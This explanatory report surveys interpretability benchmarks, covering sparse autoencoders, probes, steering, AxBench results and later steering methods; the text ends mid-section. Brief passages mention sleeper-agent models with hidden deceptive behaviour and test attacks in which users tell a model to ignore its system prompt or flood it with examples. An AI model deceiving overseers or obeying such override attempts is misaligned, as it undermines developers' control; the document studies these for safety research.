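# How interpretability benchmarks shape what the field counts as progress

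## What is an interpretability benchmark, and why is one hard to build?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. Those rules are encoded in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Most of the benchmarks in this report deal with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the network's internal computations. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work matters for safety because tests that look only at a model's outputs can miss deceptive behaviour.

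A benchmark is a standard test for comparing methods or models. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024), a study of how organisations run AI rankings, lists five parts: a task, a protocol, raw data, the ground truth (the correct answers) and the metrics that turn results into a score. A leaderboard is a public ranking of those scores. *LEGOBench* (2024) defines one as a set of methods compared on the same dataset, task and metric. The largest in its collection, for recognising objects in the ImageNet photographs, has 863 entries. Interpretability was late to adopt benchmarks because its ground truth is hard to establish. People could look at the ImageNet photographs and write down what was in them, but nobody can do the same for the inside of a language model.

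### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each activation has 512 entries.

Reading an activation one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron (one such number) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. So researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the network supposedly represents. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words.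 Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

Directions would be easy to find if a model had no more features than dimensions, but it probably has far more. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it also represented the others, at angles that caused some interference. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works because rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. In large models superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond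 to unrelated things for other reasons too.

### Working with directions

Suppose a researcher already has a concept in mind, say positive sentiment in film reviews. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from the activations of labelled reviews to tell positive from negative ones. Difference-in-means is simpler still. The researcher averages the activations of the positive reviews, averages those of the negative ones, and subtracts:

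$$v = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{positive}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{negative})$$

The result $v$ is a candidate direction for the concept, and there is nothing to train.

Both methods are supervised, meaning they learn from labelled examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) names two weaknesses of probes. A probe can find only a concept that someone has already thought of and defined well enough to label. It also detects correlation, so it may find information in the activations that the model does not use.

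Steering is one way to test whether a model uses a direction $v$. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a multiple of $v$ at some layer, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Adding a refusal direction can make a chat model decline a request it would otherwise answer.

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular task. A standard task is to complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the name "Bob", and the circuit is the part of the network that determines which name to give. To find circuits, researchers often copy activations from one run of the model into another. If they copy activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into a run about the capital of France and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations contribute to the difference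 between the model's answers to the two prompts. The experiment doesn't show how the model handles what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it is either active or inactive on a given token. Training is unsupervised, meaning it uses many activations but no labels. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents.

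Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, write the basic design as an encoder that turns the activation $x$ into latent values $h$, and a decoder that turns those back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which is how a latent comes to be inactive. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training minimises

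$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with few latents.

Researchers want to minimize L0, the average number of latents active at once. But a count doesn't change when a latent value moves slightly, so it gives the training procedure no slope to follow, and researchers penalize the sum of the latent values instead. Barez and colleagues explain that an SAE can lower this penalty without reducing the number of active latents. If it halves every latent value and doubles the length of every direction, the reconstruction stays the same and the penalty falls by half. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one. Whole benchmarks can go wrong in the same way, when the score improves without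 any improvement in what people wanted it to measure.

An SAE can in principle find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it may miss the concept a researcher wants. Sharkey and colleagues cite SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text that had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did have one.

### No answer key

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) state what it would mean for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the right features. They suppose that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown true directions $g_1, g_2, \ldots$, and they want a dictionary in which every $g_j$ has a close match. The criterion is sound, but nobody can check it on a real language model, because nobody has the list of $g_j$. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem a year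 earlier ("we don't have any ground truth for features"), so they created artificial data. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a number that would show whether their SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory.

Barez and colleagues count it as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth, so there may be no single correct answer to find. They give the example of tiny networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic with a clean mathematical description. Even in this simple case, researchers needed three attempts to explain what the networks had learned. One team published an explanation of the algorithm, a second argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader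 account covering the two.

Without an answer key, the field marks methods against four kinds of substitute.

One way to test an interpretability method is to check whether its findings are useful on a task. If a method has found the direction for a concept, that direction should help detect the concept in new text or steer the model towards it. Sharkey and colleagues also want fair comparisons with relevant baselines, on real tasks that weren't cherry-picked to suit the method. Even then, the result can be ambiguous. A direction may predict a concept without playing any part in the model's computation. An SAE may also score low because it lacks a latent for some human concept, when it is accurately reflecting a model that doesn't use that concept.

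Internal proxy metrics, such as reconstruction error and L0, are easier to compute. Researchers calculate them from the SAE and the model, without a list of concepts or any knowledge of the true features, and can do so for any model. But they have to assume that a better score means a better understanding of the model.

Researchers can only know the correct explanation for certain if they build the thing being explained. They can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that the program is the correct explanation. Or they can skip the network and generate artificial activations from directions they chose themselves, as *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did before turning to real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this on a larger scale, with features that overlap, correlate and form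 hierarchies. Known answers also let researchers test the metrics themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) constructs a "perfect oracle", an SAE whose directions are the true ones by design, and a metric that fails to rank it near the top is flawed. But there is no guarantee that real models resemble these artificial setups. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from their own toy networks.

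The last substitute is a planted behaviour. Researchers train a model to do something odd or harmful under certain conditions, and see whether an interpretability method, or a person using one, can find it. The test resembles the job that safety researchers want done. Barez and colleagues cite "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests miss, and a follow-up study that detected the behaviour from activations. But the answer key records only that the behaviour exists and what triggers it, not how the network carries it out.

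### How researchers judged progress before 2025

Much of the early evidence for SAEs consisted of examples. In one good example, which they had searched for, Cunningham and colleagues showed a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell most, as one would expect of a latent that helps the model write "let's".

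The same paper also reports less flattering results. A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activate it, then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five latents in the dictionary, in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. On average, the SAE's latents still scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two older statistical methods, at least in the earlier layers, but by the final layer they scored little better.

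Examples are weak evidence even when nobody has cherry-picked them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that arbitrarily chosen directions often have plausible-looking explanations too. They also cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which the meaning people gave to a direction changed dramatically depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

For comparing one SAE design with another, the usual evidence was a curve. A researcher trains several SAEs of the same design with different sparsity settings, then plots how well each one reconstructs activations against its L0. Allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier, so every design traces a trade-off, and a design wins if it reconstructs better at the same L0. Reconstruction can mean the squared error from the training loss. It can also mean "loss recovered", which asks how well the language model still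 works with the SAE's output in place of the original activation:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's error at predicting the next token, $H^*$ is the error with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, and $H_0$ is the error with the activation set to zero. If those were 3.0, 3.7 and 10, the SAE would recover 0.9 of the loss.

A score like that can overstate how good an SAE is, because setting a whole layer's activation to zero does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison. Even small losses in prediction take a lot of computing power to recover. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million latents that, when inserted into OpenAI's GPT-4, reduced its text prediction to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

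A more serious problem is that the curve can reward the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, meaning that exactly one latent is active on each token. It has one latent for every activation the model could produce, and each latent's direction is a copy of the corresponding activation. Its reconstruction is perfect, so no design could beat it on the curve. But it is a lookup table, and a reader of its dictionary would learn nothing about what different inputs have in common.

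Training also pushes SAEs of finite width in this direction. For example, an SAE might have one latent for words that begin with "e" and another for the word "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the first letter into the elephant latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. The general latent then means "begins with e, except elephant", which improves L0 but makes the explanation worse. This is called feature absorption. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good curve is necessary but not sufficient, so their suite also tests other qualities.

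### Construct validity

The curve lacks what psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, defines this as the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The idea developed around personality tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces it to Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever people read a test as a measure of a quality they cannot measure directly. It arises for SAEs because we cannot directly measure how well an SAE explains a model.

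One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see which other benchmarks its scores agree with. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 AI benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than the other bias benchmarks, so it may well be measuring reasoning.

Such mistakes do more harm when a benchmark has a leaderboard, because people then work to raise the score. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports the complaint that ranking leads researchers to chase small gains on a narrow set of metrics, and that these gains may not be real. A review of one leaderboard, for a text-search dataset, found no significant difference between the top three entries. This second problem concerns reliability, which is whether repeating the test would give the same score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),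 a survey of failures in AI evaluation, calls reliability necessary but insufficient for validity. The infinitely wide SAE, for example, would achieve perfect reconstruction on every run, so its score would be reliable without being valid.

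## What does AxBench measure, and why did simple methods win?

In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic showed a version of its language model Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Its researchers had found and amplified SAE latents related to the bridge. Much of the field took this as a triumph for SAEs, but Anthropic had not compared this method with simply asking Claude to talk about the bridge. Christopher Potts makes this complaint in his notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap song about interpretability that he released in June 2026.

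*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, including Potts, 2025) tested SAEs against prompting, fine-tuning and several older ways of finding directions, using the same concepts and scoring for all of them. The result is in the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders".

### The concepts and the texts

The concepts come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote a short description of each latent, such as "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues took 500 of these descriptions for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model, which has 26 layers, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model, which has 42.

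This ought to favour SAEs, because every concept on the list has a latent that is supposed to represent it, but the latents' descriptions are guesses. If a latent described as "apple trees" really responds to fruit in general, the SAE will do badly on that concept even though nothing is wrong with the latent.

For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 training examples, all responses to ordinary instructions. Half contain the concept. The supervised methods learn from these examples. The test set has new texts with and without the concept, plus "hard negatives", which look as if they contain the concept but don't. To make them, GPT-4o-mini listed words related to the concept, kept the ones with more than one meaning, and wrote texts that use an unrelated meaning. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

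### Scoring detection

In the detection task, each method scores every test text for how strongly it expresses the concept. If a method represents the concept as a direction, the score is the highest dot product between that direction and any token's activation in the text. The researchers then compute the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

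Prompting can do this task too. The researchers show a language model the concept and the text, and ask it to rate from 0 to 2 how much of the concept the text contains.

AxBench tests SAEs in two versions. The first uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. The second ignores the descriptions, scores every latent in the dictionary on the labelled training examples, and uses the one with the highest AUROC. This makes the choice of latent supervised, although the SAE itself is still unsupervised.

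### Scoring steering

In the steering task, each method has to make Gemma work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Gemma might have to explain how to sort a list of numbers while using C++ syntax. GPT-4o-mini then acts as the judge and rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept, again for whether it addresses the instruction, and again for fluency. The score for the answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

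$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer that is fluent and relevant but contains only a trace of the concept might be rated 1, 2 and 2, which gives a score of 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the concept is missing, the ratings are 0, 2 and 2 and the score is 0, whereas an ordinary mean would give 1.33. This scoring rule is sensible because an ordinary mean would reward a method for leaving the model unchanged.

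It also means that, with three possible ratings on three questions, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method's average therefore mostly reflects how often it avoids a zero. The plain SAE averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of its answers got a zero on one or more questions.

Most steering methods have a strength setting. If it is too low, the concept doesn't show up in the text, and if it is too high, the text becomes incoherent. The researchers draw ten instructions per concept, use five to pick the best strength, and report the score on the other five.

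### The results

These are averages over the two models and their four layers. A dash means that the method does not do that task.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
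| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |

LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods. LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to the model's activations on the prompt. Wu and colleagues introduced the ReFT-r1 method in the AxBench paper.

Difference-in-means is the best method for detection. It beats the plain SAE because it gets 144 examples made for the exact concept being tested, while the SAE relies on a latent chosen by a description that someone else's language model wrote. Most of the gap disappears when the SAE can use the same examples to choose its latent. So the dictionary usually contains a latent that tracks the concept, but the description often points to a different one.

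Later work suggests that the dictionary doesn't need to come from an SAE either. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds an unsupervised dictionary from about a thousand times fewer tokens. Using the same method to choose an entry, it scores 0.937 at layer 20 of the 2B model, compared with 0.911 for the SAE.

### Detection and control come apart

The probe is nearly the best method in the table at detection and the worst at steering. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples raises their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but does not improve steering. We would expect neither result if detection scores identified the directions the model uses.

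There is a simple geometric reason why a good detector can be a bad steering vector. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 3 units along one axis and by 1 unit along another. Suppose also that activations vary a lot along the first axis for unrelated reasons (a variance of 9) and hardly at all along the second (a variance of 0.1). Difference-in-means gives the direction (3, 1), which is where the concept moves the activations. A classifier wants to separate the two groups, so it cares about the shift relative to the noise. For bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, the best linear classifier is

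$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each group. Here that means dividing each shift by its variance, which gives about (0.33, 10). This direction points almost entirely along the quiet second axis. It is excellent for telling the groups apart, but adding it to an activation does not take the activation to where the concept normally puts it. AxBench doesn't test whether this is what went wrong with its probes, though it would fit with difference-in-means steering more than twice as well.

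Good steering doesn't guarantee good detection either. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trains two small add-ons, a LoRA and a "shift adapter", to steer Gemma-2-2B towards AxBench's 500 concepts, then tests them as concept detectors. The shift adapter steers nearly as well as the LoRA, but its detection AUROC is 0.571, not far above guessing, compared with 0.686 for the LoRA.

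Some of the gap in AxBench may come from tuning. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for their dictionary methods, which give each concept a direction, by how well the methods detect concepts. One of these methods, SSV, trains a vector so that adding it makes responses containing the concept more likely. It averages 0.912 on detection but only 0.026 on steering, a strange result for a vector trained to steer. A few months later, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), including several of the same people, trained a very similar kind of vector on the same kind of objective, but varied the steering strength during training and used 72 tuning runs to find good settings. At layer 20, it scored 0.568 on steering for the 2B model and 0.788 for the 9B model. A single direction can therefore steer better than the low scores in the original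 table suggest.

I would still keep the basic lesson, since latent selection is separate from tuning runs. The latent that responds to apple trees can be different from the one that makes the model talk about them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing latents by their effect on the model's output, instead of by what activates them, nearly triples the SAE's steering score.

### A classifier that never looks inside the model

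The bag-of-words classifier counts each word in a text, ignores word order, and learns a weight for each word. It does not use Gemma's activations. Its AUROC of 0.914 is 0.028 below the best method in the table and 0.003 below the SAE with the well-chosen latent.

A text's vocabulary can reveal the concept it was written to include, which is a problem for a test of interpretability methods. Many of AxBench's concepts are about vocabulary, and when GPT-4o-mini has to put "terms related to apple trees" into a text, it will write "orchard" and "blossom". The hard negatives should make concepts harder to detect this way, but a text about a bank that lends money will also contain words like "loan" and "interest", which can reveal the intended meaning of "bank".

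Difference-in-means and the probes may still have found a direction for the concept itself, rather than only picking up on wording. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases, because a method that finds the model's representation of apple trees would score nearly the same as one that finds the word "orchard". It also leaves little room for higher scores. Every method from bag of words upwards falls within 0.028, so a new method that gains 0.01 on detection hasn't shown much.

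The steering task doesn't have this problem. A list of words can't steer a model, and the scores are far apart.

### The authors' own entry

ReFT-r1 stands for rank-1 representation finetuning. For each concept it learns one direction $w$ that has to do both jobs. To detect, it computes $\text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$ for the activation $h_i$ of each token. To steer, it adds a multiple of $w$ to the activations, and during training the size of that multiple is the average of the $k$ largest detection values in the text:

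$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \text{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

Training adjusts $w$ until the model, with this change in place, assigns high probability to responses that contain the concept. A penalty pushes the detection values outside the top $k$ towards zero, so that the direction is barely active on most tokens. Using the same vector to detect and steer makes sense given the gap between the two tasks, because the vector can't specialise in one of them.

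ReFT-r1 is the only one-direction method in the table that does well at both detection and steering. Its detection score is within 0.004 of the best detector's, and it steers more than twice as well as difference-in-means.

AxBench was published together with ReFT-r1, a method that does well on it, so its results call for a little caution. The test also resembles the training, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the responses that ReFT-r1 is trained to reproduce and judges whether the steered answers contain the concept. Training on those responses helps a method produce the sort of text that this judge recognises, and difference-in-means doesn't benefit in the same way. The same group of researchers also introduced LoReFT, the best of the trained methods, a year earlier.

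On the other hand, they can hardly have rigged the contest for themselves, because they lost it. Prompting beat everything they had made.

### Is prompting a fair opponent?

Prompting belongs in the comparison because anyone who wants a model to talk about bridges can ask it to, and a method that needs access to the model's activations should offer something better than that. Potts writes that SAEs aren't even competitive at this kind of steering, and that no method that works on the model's internals beats prompting at the basic version of the task.

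Prompting has a big advantage in AxBench's steering task. The task is to follow an instruction ("include this concept"), and Gemma's developers trained the chat versions to follow instructions. A prompt states the concept in words, and the model uses what it has already learned to include it. Prompting scores therefore rise with the quality of the model, from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while difference-in-means and SAEs stay low on both.

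The prompting method is also less simple than it sounds, because a language model writes a tailored steering prompt for each concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this sort of prompt with a fixed template that just inserts the concept. On 50 concepts with the 2B model, the tailored prompt raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.11, while the template raised the concept rating by 0.77 and lowered the instruction rating by 0.30. So some of prompting's lead comes from having a language model write the prompts. The steering methods have an advantage too, since the researchers tune their strength for every concept and don't tune the prompts.

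The deeper disagreement is about what steering is for. Prompting is the right baseline if the goal is to control a model, but turning up a latent can also be an experiment to find out what the latent means. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a rebuttal on behalf of SAEs, takes this second view and treats successful steering as evidence that a latent's label is correct. I think this view is right, because a prompt doesn't involve the latent and so can't replace the experiment. That makes SAEs' loss to prompting little evidence about whether their latents are real. The loss does show that Golden Gate Claude was weak evidence that SAEs are useful for controlling models, which is what many people had taken it to demonstrate.

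Prompting also lacks some features that people want from a control method. A researcher can double a steering vector, but has no exact way to double the strength of a prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge. Prompting also doesn't provide a direction to monitor in the model's activations on other texts.

A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) can also fail when a user argues with it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that the model had to avoid following and with users who told it to ignore its system prompt. They scored suppression from 0 to 2. On Gemma-3-12B, a system prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.427, and a steering vector applied in reverse scored 0.870. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.275 and 0.734. The larger model is better at following instructions, apparently including users' instructions to ignore the system prompt.

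This advantage is specific to attacks. When Wu, Yu and colleagues tested suppression on the ordinary AxBench concepts, prompting again scored higher, 1.297 to 1.035 on the 12B model. Against a different attack, which fills the prompt with many examples of the forbidden behaviour, the vector did no better than a system prompt placed after the user's message.

### How the scores have changed since

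AxBench gave researchers a score to beat, and the first big improvement kept the single vector but changed how it was trained. RePS, a method from Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains the vector on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training favours the response with the concept when the vector is applied, and the response without the concept when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the RePS vector scores 0.892, compared with 0.322 for difference-in-means.

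*HyperSteer* (2025) trains one network that takes a description of a concept and produces a steering vector for it, instead of training a separate vector for each concept. The network can therefore also handle concepts that weren't in its training data.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAS (flow-based activation steering), which trains a network to move a model's activations in three small steps. The network takes the concept description and the current activations as input. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the path differs for each token. The network is trained on about 16,000 AxBench concepts to make responses containing the concept more likely.

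These are the scores at layer 20 for concepts that appeared in the training data, with new instructions:

| Method | What the training produces | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | A dictionary, with no concept labels | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference-in-means | One direction per concept, by subtraction | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction per concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | One direction per concept | 0.606 | 0.892 |
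| Prompting | Nothing | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | One network that writes vectors | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | One network that moves activations | 1.025 | 1.185 |

On concepts that the networks had never seen, HyperSteer drops to 0.608 on the 2B model and 0.934 on the 9B model, well below prompting's 0.762 and 1.091. FLAS scores higher than prompting on both, with 1.015 and 1.113. Jin and colleagues call it the first learned method to beat prompting consistently. It clearly beats prompting on the 2B model, but its lead on the 9B model is 0.022, from a test of 100 concepts. Their 95% interval for the 2B score runs from 0.968 to 1.060, so if the 9B score is about as uncertain, a lead of 0.022 is weak evidence that FLAS is better.

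FLAS also needs a lot of data to get there. It overtakes prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts.

For interpretability, the more interesting change is in what does the steering. A direction in the 2B model is a list of 2,304 numbers, which a researcher can compare with other directions or use as a detector. FLAS replaces it with a network of 97.6 million parameters, which itself needs explaining, though nobody has to understand it to get the higher score. Jin and colleagues do study what the network learned. Its paths through activation space are curved, and different tokens in the same text move in quite different directions (the average cosine similarity is 0.29, where 1 would mean the same direction). Limiting the network to one step lowered the score from 1.015 to 0.837. That is some evidence that adding one fixed vector everywhere is too crude.

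A different line of work began with the question of why prompting wins. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same response through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference shows what the prompt does to the model at each token. It turned out to be large at some tokens and tiny at others, while the usual steering methods push every token equally hard. Their replacement keeps a single direction $z$ and lets the strength depend on the activation:

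$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha \, \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w + b) \, z$$

Here $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly each token is steered, and $\alpha$ scales the overall strength. One version trains these parts to reproduce the activations that the prompt would have caused, while another trains them to make the prompted response likely. The method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and is simple enough that a person could inspect which tokens it acts on. Of the high-scoring methods, it seems to be the one from which people have learned the most about how models work.

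Comparing scores across papers is risky, though. The original held-out concepts aren't public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports AxBench results on 10 concepts with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Scores also depend on the model. On the newer Gemma-3 models, with longer answers and 100 concepts, Wu, Yu and colleagues got 1.486 and 1.547 from prompting, compared with 1.230 and 1.269 from their best vectors. LoReFT trained with RePS, which had beaten prompting on the 2B model, scored only 0.436 on the largest model.

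The harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero, but it penalizes a rating of 1 much less. If an answer is otherwise perfect, raising its concept rating from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1.5. If stronger steering then raises the concept rating to 2 but lowers the instruction rating to 1, the score is still 1.5. A method can therefore score well while making answers less relevant, as long as they stay slightly relevant.

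*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how much this matters by setting a minimum for the fluency and instruction ratings. A minimum of 1.0 barely lowers the scores. Above 1.2 the scores fall sharply, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lose the most. At 1.7, at least one method fails on each of the 50 concepts.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on eleven side effects that AxBench's three ratings don't cover. These included losses in mathematics and general knowledge, social bias, and willingness to answer harmful requests. The strongest version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method beat prompting on AxBench's score, but it also made the model worse on the eleven measures, by an average of 11 to 12% of each measure's range. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting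 without causing more side effects, on either model. Yang and colleagues also gave the 2B model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, while FLAS kept 43%.

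## Does the advantage of supervised methods hold under other labels and tasks?

AxBench evaluated each SAE using one latent per concept, usually the one whose machine-written description had supplied the concept. Wu and colleagues concede that the SAEs scored poorly partly because these descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts. Two groups have since looked for better latents or labels, and both steered far more effectively with SAEs from Gemma Scope, the collection AxBench used.

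### What activates a latent and what it does

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov give every latent two scores. Both start from the "logit lens", which multiplies a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into predictions. The product gives how strongly the direction promotes each token, and Arad and her colleagues keep the top 20 tokens.

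The input score looks at the tokens on which the latent is most active and gives the share of them that are on this list. The output score takes an experiment. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), turn the latent up strongly, and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and probability $p$, they compute

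$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is the change in $P$ when the latent is turned up. It needs no labelled examples and only one run of the model per latent.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. In early layers, most have high input scores and almost no effect on the output, while in the last third of the model, most have low input scores and a strong effect on the output. One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Turning it up a lot makes the model write "school school school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up gives a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A description based on what activates the layer 22 latent might never mention hair.

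Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, dropping latents with low output scores:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

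They report a near-tripling by comparing the fourth row with the first. Compared with their own rerun, the filtered score was 1.9 times as high at layer 20 but only 1.2 times as high at layer 31, where three-quarters of the improvement came from running the test again. They suggest that the rerun scored differently because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. But different instructions shouldn't move an average over hundreds of concepts that much, so something in the steering procedure probably differed too.

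The filter also changes which concepts are averaged, because it drops a concept whose latent scores too low instead of searching for a better latent. In a separate sample, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. LoRA's score covers all 500 concepts, including those for which the SAE had no useful latent. So the output score is a good way to predict which latents will steer, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no such latent.

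Other ways of choosing latents also help. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects them by how much they change the model's confidence in its predictions. This raised the steering score on three models, with the smallest relative gain on Gemma-2-9B. But according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), none of the selection methods it tested improves consistently as more latents are used at once, because lower-ranked latents have little effect or steer the model in the wrong direction.

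### Labels from Stack Exchange

Mikkel Godsk Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen changed the labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, they use posts from eleven sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where people tag their own posts. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb". For each latent, Jørgensen and Hansen measure the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and predict that the post has a given tag if the share passes a threshold. They score the match between latent and tag with

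$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}$$

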